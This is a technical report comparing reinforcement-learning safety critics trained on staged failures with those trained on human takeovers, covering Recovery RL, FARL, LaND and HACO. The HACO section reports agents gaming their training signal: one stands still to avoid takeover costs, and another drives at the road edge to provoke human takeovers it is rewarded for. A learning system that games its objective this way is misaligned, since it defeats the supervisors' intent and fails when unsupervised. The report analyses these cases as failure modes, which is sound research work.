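# Training safety critics on actual failures or on human takeovers

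## What a safety critic is and what it can learn from

A safety critic is a learned function that scores an action in a given situation by how likely a bad event is to follow. Safety critics are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that controls, say, a robot or a car) improves by trial and error. A real robot that explores will eventually drop what it is holding, fall over or hit a wall, and someone then has to clear up before learning can continue. A safety critic lets the agent check an action before carrying it out, and do something else if the score is too high.

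A safety critic can learn from two kinds of examples. A *failure critic* learns from actual failures, which are events that break a stated safety constraint, such as a collision or a fall. A *takeover critic* learns from moments when a human supervisor took control from the agent, usually to prevent a failure. Both can use the same equations and much the same code, but they predict different events, which matters when choosing between them, combining them or evaluating either one. Most of the evidence comes from robots and simulated driving.

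### The reinforcement-learning loop

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a small electric car to stay in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. Their set-up contains all the basic parts. At each step the agent receives a *state*, which here is a camera image together with the car's speed and steering angle. It responds with an *action*, which consists of a steering angle and a target speed. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*. The environment then returns a new state and a *reward*, a number whose total the agent tries to maximise. Kendall and colleagues set the reward to the car's forward speed and ended the *episode*, or run of the task, when the safety driver took control. The rewards of an episode therefore added up to the distance the car covered before the driver stepped in.

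Agents usually discount future rewards, multiplying a reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Kendall and colleagues used 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a third as much as an immediate one. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, interprets γ in three ways. The agent may care more about the near future, the discount may be a device for making learning less noisy, or the episode may have a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. The third interpretation is the useful one for safety critics because it turns the discount into a time horizon. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example that at ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to an expected lifetime of about two seconds.

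Each step produces a record of the state, action, reward and next state. A *replay buffer* stores these records, and the learning algorithm samples from it repeatedly. As the policy changes, the buffer soon holds behaviour that the current policy would no longer produce. *On-policy* learning estimates the future outcomes of the policy that generated the data, while *off-policy* learning estimates those of one policy from data that another generated. In Jensen's pair of textbook algorithms, SARSA (on-policy) updates its estimate with the action the agent actually took next, while Q-learning (off-policy) uses the action that currently looks best, whatever the agent did. The car learned off-policy because the researchers added random noise to its commands during training, so the buffer held actions slightly different from those the policy chose. The gap between the recorded actions and the policy's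 own is wider when a human supervisor takes over, since the agent chose none of the actions recorded then.

### From reward to risk

An ordinary *critic* estimates the future reward that follows an action. A safety critic uses the same method but replaces the reward with a signal about a *constraint*, a condition that the agent must not break. The signal, c, is 1 at each step where the agent breaks the constraint and 0 at every other step. Shithil and Liu (2026) describe sources for this signal in *SEVI*, a safety layer for robot arms that learn on real hardware. In simulation, the program's state already shows whether an object has toppled or the arm has left its workspace. On a physical robot, the signal comes from force limits, keep-out regions or a person's annotations of failures.

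The recursion with which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained their safety critic is still the one that Shithil and Liu use:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy picks there. E is the average over randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. If the event is happening now, c is 1, the second term is 0 and the score is 1. If not, c is 0 and the score is the average score one step later, multiplied by γ. Applying the rule repeatedly over many records passes information about an event, such as a crash, back to the actions that led up to it.

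Suppose a robot is carrying a glass and has two steps left. It has a 10% chance of dropping the glass on the first step and, if it didn't drop the glass then, a 20% chance on the second. With γ = 1, the score at the start is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is the probability that the robot drops the glass.

The factor (1 − c) treats the event as the end of the episode, so each possible future contains the event at most once, and the average count over futures is the share in which it happens. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) points out that the score is a probability when γ = 1 and the episode ends at the event. *Assured RL* (2020) proves a similar undiscounted recursion for the probability of violating a constraint. Without the factor, if the episode continued after the event, a robot lying on the floor would collect another 1 at every step, and the score would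 measure the number of bad steps instead of the probability of the event.

Designers usually set γ below 1, which gives less weight to later events. In the example, γ = 0.9 lowers the score to about 0.24. The score is then the probability that the event happens before the episode stops, if the episode has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at random at each step. In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) explain that the undiscounted recursion may have many solutions in a task that can run for ever. One useless solution gives every state and action a score of 1, which always satisfies the equation because c + (1 − c) × 1 = 1. A discount leaves a single solution, but they argue that it also makes the critic less accurate, and that designers compensate with conservative thresholds that restrict exploration further. Their method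 drops the discount and supplies the critic with states known in advance to be safe, though they develop it only for deterministic dynamics and a finite set of actions, with early tests on a simulated pendulum.

A neural network usually approximates Q. Each training step samples a record from the buffer, computes the right-hand side of the recursion with a slowly updated copy of the network, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. *MESA* (2021) gives this loss in full. The critic's estimates also depend on where a′ comes from. Srinivasan and colleagues took it from the recorded data. They saw that a buffer going back to the start of training would make the critic too pessimistic, because a careful action would look dangerous if a random early policy had followed it with reckless ones. So they trained the critic on fresh episodes from a policy that the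 critic already constrained.

### Failures or takeovers as the event

In the recursion, c can mark either a collision or the moment when a supervisor took the controls. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the second kind of signal, giving a reward of −1 to the step just before a human intervention and 0 to all others, and trains with a standard off-policy algorithm. With the sign flipped, the learned value is close to a takeover score. It is a discounted count of interventions rather than a probability, because an episode in this set-up can continue after an intervention and contain several more.

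A failure critic estimates how often the policy, starting from a given state and action, ends in a failure. A takeover critic estimates how often it ends in a human takeover, which depends on the person as well as on the danger. Luo and colleagues explicitly assume that the supervisor is more likely to intervene when the agent acts badly, but they do not require the supervisor to act well afterwards. A user study in *Q-OIL* (2026) gives some support for separating when people intervene from how well they then act. Eight people supervised a robot in training on three simulated tasks, and the human's action was better than the robot's, as measured by a reference value function, in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections.

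The same study shows that a takeover doesn't always signal danger. Participants stepped in when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful, but also when it was making too little progress. A critic trained on such a log would score slow progress as risk. This report examines whether c should mark the failure or the takeover, and what follows from that choice.

### What the score is for

Designers use a safety critic in three ways. The most direct is to reject actions. Srinivasan and colleagues set a *risk threshold*, gave zero probability to every action with a score above it, and let the policy sample from the rest. This assumes that at least one acceptable action remains and that the agent can find it in time.

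Another option is to switch to a *recovery policy*, a different controller that steers the agent away from danger and then hands control back. Shithil and Liu prefer this because a critic alone can only reject an action, and the system must then search for a substitute, whereas a recovery policy supplies one. They trained theirs on demonstrations in which people steered the robot out of near-failure states, and they switch to it when the score is high or when the critic has too little evidence to be trusted. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) had used a similar scheme. Its agent learned a second policy for undoing the task, and a critic estimated how well that policy could return the agent to the start. If the estimate for a proposed action was too low, the agent dropped the action and the second policy took over.

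The critic can also be used only during training, as a penalty. The designer multiplies the critic's score by a weight and adds the result to the loss that the policy minimises. The weight rises while the average score is above the threshold and falls while it is below. This is the Lagrangian method of constrained optimisation, which Srinivasan and colleagues combined with rejection. A false alarm shifts the policy a little when the critic is a penalty, whereas it immediately blocks a useful action when the critic is a filter. But a penalty alone cannot block a bad action at run time.

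### Taking over, stopping and resetting

Papers on robot learning use the word "intervention" for at least three human acts. A takeover in the strict sense comes before the failure. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) describes one. While a simulated drone tries to land, the supervisor can hold down a joystick trigger to override the agent, fly the drone back on course and then release the trigger. The episode continues, and the log includes the supervisor's actions. Unlike a demonstration, in which a person performs the whole task, a takeover covers only the part that seemed to need correcting.

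A stop ends the episode, but it may not include a correction, and its cause may have nothing to do with the agent. Kendall and colleagues had to stop some runs because other drivers wanted to use the road. They gave the safety driver an "undo" command that discarded the episode and restored the model to its earlier state. If a log doesn't mark such stops, a critic trained on it will wrongly treat them as examples of danger.

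A reset comes after a failure, when someone has to put the scene back in order. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Intervention-requiring Failures" for accidents such as spilled water or broken glass. The 73.1% reduction it reports is in these accidents, not in how often a supervisor had to rescue the robot. Eysenbach and colleagues also count manual resets as a sign that the agent got into a state it could not leave. In a small grid world, a more cautious threshold for approving actions cut these resets by 78% without lengthening training. For labelling, a log of resets is therefore closer to failure data than to takeover data.

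Real datasets often mix the three. Kendall and colleagues' safety driver took the wheel once the car could not recover. This ended the episode, and the car then went back to the centre of the lane. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) uses a single disengagement signal from a sidewalk robot for both collisions and near misses. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates the human's roles by purpose: taking control prevents harm, a corrective action gives the agent something to learn from, an audit establishes what happened, and an approval authorises a change to the system. It adds that a rescue changes how the agent should learn from the episode. One reason is *censoring*, which means that the takeover cuts off the agent's behaviour before anyone can find out whether it would have led to a failure.

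### What the comparison has to answer

Human supervisors take over before a failure happens, and nervous ones step in when nothing would have gone wrong, so a critic trained on takeovers tends to score safe actions as dangerous. A critic trained on failures can overestimate or underestimate danger. The unsafe early policies that worried Srinivasan and colleagues inflate its danger scores, while Shithil and Liu warn that learned models of a robot's world, trained on few unsafe examples, can be too optimistic in unfamiliar situations.

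Training a critic on actual failures breaks equipment and requires labour to reset after each failure. Training one on human takeovers may spare the equipment, but a person has to watch the whole time, including the long stretches when nothing happens.

Failure scores and takeover scores both depend on the policy, through a′, so a new policy can make either of them wrong. A takeover score also depends on one supervisor's reaction time, patience and understanding of the task, so it may become inaccurate when someone else supervises, even if the robot and the room have not changed.

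## Training a critic on observed failures

A failure critic can learn only from recorded failures, so its designer has to decide where those failures will come from. In Recovery RL (2020), Thananjeyan and colleagues caused them on purpose. Designs from 2026 still use the method's structure or treat it as a baseline. It divides the agent into a *task policy*, which pursues reward without regard to safety, and a *recovery policy*, which takes over when the critic's score is too high.

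### Recovery RL step by step

The method starts from offline data, which is collected before the agent begins to learn its task. The data must include violations, preferably of many kinds, but it doesn't have to show the task being done well. In the navigation tasks, the agent is a point moving among obstacles. Thananjeyan and colleagues started it at random positions and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In two block-lifting tasks, a gripper has to extract a red block without toppling any block, where toppling is defined as tilting a block by 15 degrees or more. To collect data for these tasks, a simple controller drove the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to the commands once the gripper was close enough to knock something over.

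They also used a physical robot, a cable-driven surgical arm called the da Vinci Research Kit, which had to reach a target without touching plastic obstacles. Again they started the tip of the arm at random positions and guided it toward the nearest obstacle. A neural network estimated from the arm's readings whether it was colliding with something, so on the real robot even the failure label was an estimate.

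The researchers then pretrained the critic on the offline data by minimising the squared error between the two sides of the recursion. To be pessimistic, they trained two copies and used the higher of the two scores. They pretrained the recovery policy on the same data and tried two versions of it. The *model-free* version is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest critic score. The *model-based* version first learns how actions change the state, then searches at every step for a short sequence of actions with the lowest total score. Both versions rely on the critic, so errors in its scores also misdirect the recovery.

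The designer then chooses the discount γ and the risk threshold ε, which have to be chosen together. On the surgical arm, γ was 0.55 and ε was 0.05. A collision certain to happen in k steps then has a score of 0.55ᵏ, which is 0.30 at two steps and just over 0.05 at five. The arm therefore stops about five steps before a certain collision, or one step before a collision with a 9% chance of happening. In the simulated tasks, γ ranged from 0.5 to 0.85 and ε from 0.05 to 0.35. A higher γ gives earlier warning, but if γ is too high, large scores cover so much of the space that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart. The researchers found this when they plotted the critic for the navigation tasks.

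Once the agent starts learning its task, the recovery policy replaces any proposed action that scores above ε. Suppose the task policy proposes driving at a wall and the recovery policy turns the agent away. If the task policy's buffer records the turn as the action, the task policy gets no information about its own proposal and may keep making it. Recovery RL therefore *relabels* the action in this buffer, pairing the proposed action with what happened next, as if driving at the wall had led to a turn. The critic and the recovery policy use a separate buffer, which keeps the action the agent carried out.

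All three components keep learning from new experience. Because the recovery policy is active while the agent collects that experience, the critic learns to estimate how often the task and recovery policies together end in a violation. A risky action should get a low risk score if the recovery policy can reliably prevent a violation afterward, but that score would underestimate the risk of running the task policy alone.

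### How well Recovery RL worked

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each of six simulated tasks with 10 random seeds and the physical task, on a surgical arm, with 3. They measured the ratio of successes to constraint violations, adding one to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the surgical arm. Most of the difference came from safety, because the other methods often completed the task about as many times but violated constraints far more.

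We can learn little from these gains about the value of failure data, because four of the five rival safety methods used the same pretrained critic. All four used it as a penalty during training, and one of them, Srinivasan and colleagues' SQRL, also used it to reject actions. The comparison is better evidence for using a separate recovery policy.

The stronger evidence for failure data comes from ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) on the block-lifting task without a moving obstacle. Performance fell sharply when the researchers skipped pretraining, but much less when they pretrained the critic and recovery policy without updating them online afterwards. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task. The pretraining ablation affected the critic and the recovery policy together, so it can't show how much each depended on the failure data.

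The method also needed less data than the main experiments used. On the same task, performance stayed good when the researchers cut the offline set from 20,000 transitions to 1,000, and got significantly worse only below that. The full set had 363 violating states, so the smaller set had about 18 if the proportion stayed the same.

The researchers also recorded whether the recovery policy was already active when a violation happened. If it was, the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to prevent the violation. Otherwise, the critic had missed the danger.

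| Task | Offline transitions | Violating states among them | Later violations with recovery already active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | almost no violations |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | almost no violations |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
| Block lifting | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
| Block lifting, moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
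| Surgical arm from images | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

The ranges cover both kinds of recovery policy, but the surgical arm used only the model-free kind. In ordinary block lifting, the critic almost always gave a warning, though some warnings may have come too late, since the researchers counted late alarms as recovery errors. On the surgical arm, it missed every violation that occurred. The arm's offline data had a larger share of violations than the block-lifting data, so a shortage of failure examples doesn't obviously explain the misses. Learning from camera images on real hardware may have been harder, but the experiment doesn't separate the possible causes.

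### Looking a few steps ahead with a world model

Li and colleagues work with robots that have already learned a reasonable task policy from demonstrations and need to improve it through practice. Their method, Failure-Aware RL (FARL), keeps the threshold and the recovery policy but replaces the recursion with a *world model*, a network that predicts how a compressed description of the scene will change after an action. They add an output to this network to predict the failure signal c.

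To score a proposed action, the program runs the model forward for H steps, with the current task policy choosing the later actions, and adds up the predicted signals:

C_H = c_t + γ c_{t+1} + γ² c_{t+2} + … + γᴴ c_{t+H}

Failures more than H steps ahead do not affect the score, but Li and colleagues found that a short lookahead was enough for their manipulation tasks. Because the calculation uses the current task policy, the score changes when that policy changes, whereas a critic trained with the recursion must be retrained first. The world model can still become outdated if the policy moves into unfamiliar situations. Because the sum lacks the factor (1 − c), C_H is a discounted count of failure steps, not a probability.

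FARL uses three kinds of demonstration. Task demonstrations show the robot doing its job and train the task policy. Recovery demonstrations show it getting out of situations close to failure and train the recovery policy. Failure demonstrations show the actions that lead to an accident and are used with the task demonstrations to train the world model. In simulation, Li and colleagues used 20 task trajectories and 120 scripted recovery trajectories for each task, plus between 20,000 and 200,000 transitions containing failures. They produced the failures by adding noise to the pretrained task policy, to get the kinds of accident the robot would be likely to have while practising. For the real robot arm, people teleoperated it into failure states, and 40 to 80 trajectories of each kind were enough.

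The simulated tests used FailureBench, a set of four tasks that the same researchers adapted from an existing benchmark. The robot must push a puck or kick a ball without letting it leave the workspace, or push an object to a target without hitting a wall or a vase. During a million steps of practice, FARL had an average of 43.6% fewer episodes with a failure than the same training without a safety critic. It still had between 879 such episodes in the ball task, Bounded Soccer, and 3,393 in the wall task. The 73.1% reduction already mentioned is the average on the real arm, over 50 practice episodes per task. That comparison counts state-action pairs in failure, so a long failure weighs more than a short one.

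To test whether the world model mattered, Li and colleagues swapped in Recovery RL's critic and kept the rest of FARL. Failure episodes rose from 879 to 1,687 in Bounded Soccer, by about 32% in the puck task and by about 25% in the wall task. The 14% rise in the vase task means little because FARL's results there varied widely between runs. The researchers conclude that predicting the next few steps explicitly works better than a simple learned score. But the swap changed several things, including the network, the horizon and the training objective. FARL also freezes its world model during practice, whereas Recovery RL was designed to keep updating its critic, and the researchers don't report whether the swapped-in critic was allowed to update.

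FARL also treats replaced actions differently. It uses PPO, an on-policy algorithm, and trains the task policy on the recovery action that the robot carried out, without relabelling. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage because the task policy learns from a better action than its own. They prove that it improves learning if the recovery policy is usually safe and safe actions also tend to earn more reward. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) argue that on-policy updates become biased when they treat another controller's actions as the task policy's own. They say that Recovery RL's relabelling is consistent with its off-policy algorithm but would cause the same bias in PPO. They drop the recovery controller's steps from the policy-gradient sum but still count the rewards from those steps.

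The difference mattered in Daneshmand and colleagues' hardest simulated task, a four-legged robot whose recovery controller failed in 8.7% of its interventions. Their method reached the target performance on all 10 seeds, but on only 2 without this masking. FARL's returns mostly matched or exceeded those of its unprotected baseline, so the bias did no obvious damage there. The bias is more of a concern when the recovery policy often fails.

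### Labelling states by the time to failure

Recursion and world models both build a long-range forecast out of one-step predictions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) instead labels each state directly after an episode ends, using a simulated four-legged robot. A state is labeled "unsafe" if the robot fails within the next H steps and "safe" if it doesn't. The critic then learns to classify states, or states together with actions. It outputs the probability of staying safe, the reverse of the scores described so far.

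A stumble just before a fall is part of the fall, but the state half a second earlier may have been recoverable. Ju and colleagues therefore give unsafe states less weight the earlier they occur before the failure. An unsafe state n steps before the failure has a weight of 0.95ⁿ in the training loss, while every safe state has a weight of 1. The weight is 0.60 at 10 steps before a fall and 0.28 at 25 steps.

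This weighting lowers the critic's risk estimates. Suppose that half of all visits to some state end in a fall exactly 25 steps later. A classifier that minimises the weighted loss would put the risk at 0.28 × 0.5 / (0.28 × 0.5 + 0.5), or about 22%. The sampling raises the estimates. As the policy improves, falls become rare, and a critic trained only on recent experience could lose what it had learned about them. Ju and colleagues keep unsafe examples in a separate buffer and draw 80% of every training batch from it. This preserves old failures but makes danger look more common than it is. The output can rank states by danger, but a user shouldn't read it as a failure rate without checking it against real episodes.

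The critic is an *ensemble* of five networks trained from different random starting points. They tend to agree unless the situation is unfamiliar. Because a single network can be confidently wrong, Ju and colleagues combine the predictions using conditional value at risk, which here averages the two most pessimistic of the five (40%). If the combined estimate is heading too low, a filter makes the smallest change to the action that should correct it, without switching to a separate recovery policy.

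The robot did best with a horizon of H = 25 steps, or half a second. A horizon of 50 steps made the critic harder to train and too cautious on unfamiliar ground, so the filter intervened more and sometimes lowered the success rate. However, the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, which matters to anyone reproducing the work.

Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots that labels the early part of an episode safe and the last tenth of a second before a fall unsafe. The comparison was run in simulation, where falls do no damage. On flat ground, their critic gave warning an average of 30 steps before a fall, against 12 for SafeFall, and its rate of missed failures was 8.0%, against 16.8%. Its rate of false alarms, which lead to unnecessary interventions, was higher, at 7.4% against 1.6%. Overall accuracy was about 62% for both.

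### Failures have to happen somewhere

Training a critic on a real robot's failures requires someone to let the robot fail. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that their offline data requires violations in the environment, but argue that a person can supervise these so that the robot has fewer uncontrolled accidents later. Daneshmand and colleagues make a related point about learning entirely from stored data, which adds no new falls but relies on a dataset that involved falls when it was collected.

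Researchers can set up failures that do little or no damage. In a real-robot task, Li and colleagues only assumed that the object was fragile, and treated contact with the wall as if it had caused damage. This works when the dangerous event is easy to recognise before any harm follows, but it is less useful when the harm depends on details that a harmless substitute lacks, such as how a full glass spills.

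Another option is to generate extra failures from recorded ones. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) transfers the robot's motion from a recorded failure to the opening scene of a successful recording, then uses a video-generating world model to predict what would happen. The paper's two-armed robot picks up reels of electronic parts, passes them from one arm to the other and stacks them. A failure detector trained on 66 real episodes found 28 of 36 failures in a separate test session and raised 5 false alarms in 41 clean episodes. With 75 generated failure clips added to the training data, it found 33 of the failures and raised no false alarms.

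That is a useful gain from failures already recorded, though it comes from one small test. The detector also had an easier task than a safety critic, because it only had to recognise a failure in progress on video, while a critic has to score an action before the failure begins. The method also needs real failures to copy. Santhosh and colleagues used 23 of them as sources of motion for the 75 clips.

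### Staged failures and natural ones

Staged failures may not look like the accidents the agent would have on its own. Steering at the nearest obstacle produces many direct collisions, but probably few cases where the agent clips a corner while trying to reach its goal. It also produces few examples of the agent turning away from a nearby obstacle, which is what a recovery policy must do. Adding noise to the task policy, as Li and colleagues did in simulation, should produce failures closer to natural ones. Even then, the match is best at the start of practice and may get worse as the policy improves, because the world model stays frozen.

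The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Guardian* (2025), which uses vision-language models to detect robot failures, treats autonomous robot failures as more realistic than those a person produces by teleoperation. But it also ran a robot policy on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failures per task by hand, and found that their overall distribution was similar to that of its artificially designed failures. Careful design can apparently reproduce common failures, at least when the designers can check their list against real ones, but three failures per task are too few to show much about rare ones.

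The training data needs to match the policy's successes as well as its failures. *Foresight* (2026), which builds a failure detector on a world model, gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a toy lion and then a banana. Some policies fail once they miss the lion, but another picks up the banana and then goes back for the lion. A detector trained only on the less capable policies may classify this recovery as a failure, because every similar episode in its data ended in failure. A safety critic could make the same mistake if its data includes near-failures but no recoveries from them.

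### Failures that nobody tried

If the offline data contains collisions with walls but no spills, then c is 0 in every record that resembles the start of a spill, or there are no such records. Nothing in the data trains the critic to give these situations a high score. Its score for them comes from the network's extrapolation, and more training on the same data won't help.

A world model can fail in the same way. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that must avoid two forbidden areas. The world model's training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe place. A critic using this prediction would approve the drive. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that such optimistic predictions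 delay safety interventions when they are most needed. This warning applies to any critic that gets its score from a world model, as FARL's does.

The usual remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous. Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next state, measure how much they disagree, and count high disagreement as a failure alongside the known ones. They set the cut-off so that a chosen share of familiar data falls below it. Shithil and Liu's method switches to recovery when evidence is thin for the same purpose, but it uses a single critic to estimate both the risk and the uncertainty.

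Shithil and Liu tested their critic on a real robot learning to insert a USB plug. The robot averaged 15 unsafe events in three hours of training, compared with 35 when it used a critic that gives only a risk score. When they used their own critic's risk score without its uncertainty, the count was 32, so most of the improvement came from responding to uncertainty where the critic had little evidence.

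The remedy has limits. When Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables, their critic detected only 57% of unsafe trajectories, down from 82% in familiar conditions, while the ordinary critic detected 51%. They also trained their critic on 20, 100 and then 200 recorded examples of one specific failure, in which the robot gets stuck between two ports. The critic's uncertainty fell with each increase, so even for a single kind of failure in one place, going from 100 examples to 200 still reduced uncertainty.

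## Training a critic on human takeovers

When a person already supervises a robot, every takeover in the log can serve as a label for training a critic, so no accidents have to be staged. But the log only shows when the person took control. The robot may have made its mistake earlier, or made no mistake. The designer has to decide which step to penalize, how heavily, and what to assume about the steps that follow. LaND, HACO and RLIF differ in these choices, and later work has varied them.

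### LaND: predicting takeovers along a planned path

LaND, the sidewalk-robot method of Kahn and colleagues, predicts takeovers for a sequence of future actions. Its network receives one camera image and H planned steering commands, and for each of the H steps it outputs the probability that the robot will be under human control. The researchers train it as a classifier on the logged data, labeling every step under human control as 1 and weighting all steps equally.

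After a real takeover, the person steers the robot back onto the sidewalk. Kahn and colleagues leave this rescue out of the training sequence, fill the remaining steps with random commands from the dataset, and label all of those steps as takeovers. The network therefore learns that no action can undo a takeover, and its output for a given step is the probability that a takeover has happened by then.

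A planner searches over 8,192 candidate command sequences for one with a low sum of these probabilities. The robot carries out the first command and plans again. Over ten steps, a takeover certain to come at step 3 adds 8 to the sum, while one at step 10 adds only 1, so when a takeover can't be avoided, the planner tends to select a sequence that delays it.

The network takes the planned actions as an input, so its score doesn't depend on a policy the way a score from the recursion does. A different planner could use the same network if its plans resembled the actions in the log. Kahn and colleagues still recommend collecting data with LaND itself, so that the takeovers come from LaND's own mistakes.

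Takeovers are rare, so the researchers fill half of every training batch with sequences that end in one. This inflates the scores, as oversampling falls does for Ju and colleagues' critic. If one recorded sequence in ten ends in a takeover, raising that share to half multiplies the odds by nine. A situation with a true risk of 10% then gets a score of 50%. The inflation matters little to a planner that only compares sequences.

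### What the sidewalk robot achieved

Kahn and colleagues recorded 17.4 km of driving in six hours while a person followed the robot with a remote control. The log has 34,800 data points, one every half metre, and 1,926 takeovers, or about one every 9 metres. On 2.3 km of sidewalk that was not in the training data, LaND drove an average of 87.5 metres between takeovers. A policy trained to copy the recorded actions averaged 13.4 metres, and a reinforcement-learning baseline averaged 2.0. LaND's average is imprecise because it implies only about 26 takeovers on the test route, but its lead over the other two policies is large.

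The 2.0-metre baseline also learned from takeovers. It reimplemented Kendall and colleagues' lane-keeping method, with a reward of −1 for each takeover and 0 otherwise, and used the same log as LaND. The estimation method therefore matters as well as the label. The comparison doesn't measure how much, because the baseline also compressed its images with a separate network and learned from a fixed log, whereas Kendall and colleagues' car had practised on its own road. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't replicate the earlier methods exactly.

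In another test, LaND drove 1.3 km of new sidewalk, trained on the results and drove the same stretch again. Takeovers fell from about 13 to 6, and the average distance between them rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres. Some of that gain may come from having trained on the same stretch.

LaND uses the same takeover signal for near misses and for failures, defined as hitting an obstacle or driving into the street or a driveway. LaND is therefore partly a failure critic, and we can't tell from its results how well it would have done with a supervisor who always stepped in early.

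### HACO: a cost for disagreeing with the human

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), a person supervises a simulated car in traffic, with their hands on a steering wheel. The method is known as HACO. When the person takes over, the program records their action alongside the one the agent would have taken. The cost of a takeover depends on how much the two differ:

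C(s, aₙ) = 1 − (aₙ · aₕ) / (‖aₙ‖ ‖aₕ‖)

Here aₙ is the agent's action and aₕ is the human's. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so the cost is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose an action consists of a steering value and a throttle value, with negative throttle for braking. If the agent accelerates straight ahead while the human brakes in a straight line, the cost is 2. If both brake in a straight line, the cost is 0 even if the agent brakes gently and the human brakes hard, because the cosine ignores the size of the actions.

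HACO charges this cost only at the first step of a takeover. Every other step costs 0, including the rest of the human's driving. The critic, Q^int, then learns the expected total of future costs:

Q^int(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ E[Q^int(s′, a′)]

The next action a′ comes from the agent's policy, and Li, Peng and Zhou set γ to 0.99, so the sum continues through the takeover and into the agent's later actions. In a takeover record, the next state s′ is the result of the human's action. The score for a rejected action therefore combines that action's own cost with the costs that follow the human's intervention, and includes no estimate of the crash that might have followed without it.

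HACO uses Q^int as a penalty while training the policy. It also trains a second critic, the *proxy value*, to score the human's actions high and the agent actions they replaced low. The agent learns to drive from these scores, without an external reward. Neither critic receives any signal about collisions, and Li, Peng and Zhou did not test Q^int as a filter that rejects actions. HIRL, an earlier scheme, filters actions with a classifier that imitates a supervisor's decisions to block them.

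### When the human reacts late

A driver needs time to notice a mistake and react. By then the agent may already be correcting it, and a fixed penalty at the start of the takeover would punish the correction. Li, Peng and Zhou therefore based the penalty on the cosine similarity between the agent's action and the human's, so it is small if the agent is already steering the way the human wants.

Another agent, trained with a fixed cost of 1, stayed where it started in testing and never reached a destination. A parked car gives a supervisor little reason to intervene, so standing still is an easy way to avoid the cost. This result comes from a single run with one person.

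The cosine avoids penalizing a correct action, but it doesn't shift the penalty to the earlier mistake. Suppose the agent swerves and starts to straighten up, and then the human takes over and straightens up too. The cost is close to 0, so the recursion passes almost nothing back to the swerve. The critic may learn very little from a justified takeover.

### When the agent provokes takeovers

Li, Peng and Zhou also removed Q^int and kept the proxy value. The agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. During training this made the human take over, and the human's actions had high proxy values. The recursion passed those values back to the steps before the takeover, so driving toward the edge got a high value too. In testing there was no human to take over, and the success rate was 0.

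*Q-OIL* rewards takeover steps instead of penalising them, on the reasoning that even a poor human correction points to behaviour worth exploring. This creates a similar problem, because the bonus could encourage the mistakes that lead to takeovers. To prevent this, *Q-OIL* uses two critics. One learns only from the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of future reward from the first, so the bonus never spreads to earlier steps. Success fell with larger bonuses when there was a single critic, but stayed stable over a fifty-fold range of bonus sizes when there were two.

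### How well HACO's drivers performed

Li, Peng and Zhou trained policies on 50 driving scenes, then tested them on 50 others with no supervisor. They compared HACO with SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm, and with two imitation methods, HG-DAgger and IWR, in which the policy copies the human's actions during takeovers.

| Method | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Violations per test episode | Test success |
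|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SAC, collisions penalised in the reward | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |
| SAC with a Lagrangian penalty | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 0.72 | 73% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 3.39 | 64% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 4% |

The low number of violations in training was due in large part to the human supervisor, since HG-DAgger had almost as few even though it barely learned to drive. In testing, HACO was about as safe as SAC, and neither came close to the human expert's 0.16 violations per episode. HACO's main advantage was that it needed less data, about 50 minutes of supervised driving, with the human in control for roughly 28% of the steps.

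The supervisor's style also affected the test success rate, which was only 40% when the person took over less often and drove for longer each time. This result, also from a single run, may reflect Q^int's dependence on the first step of each takeover, because fewer takeovers mean fewer costs to learn from.

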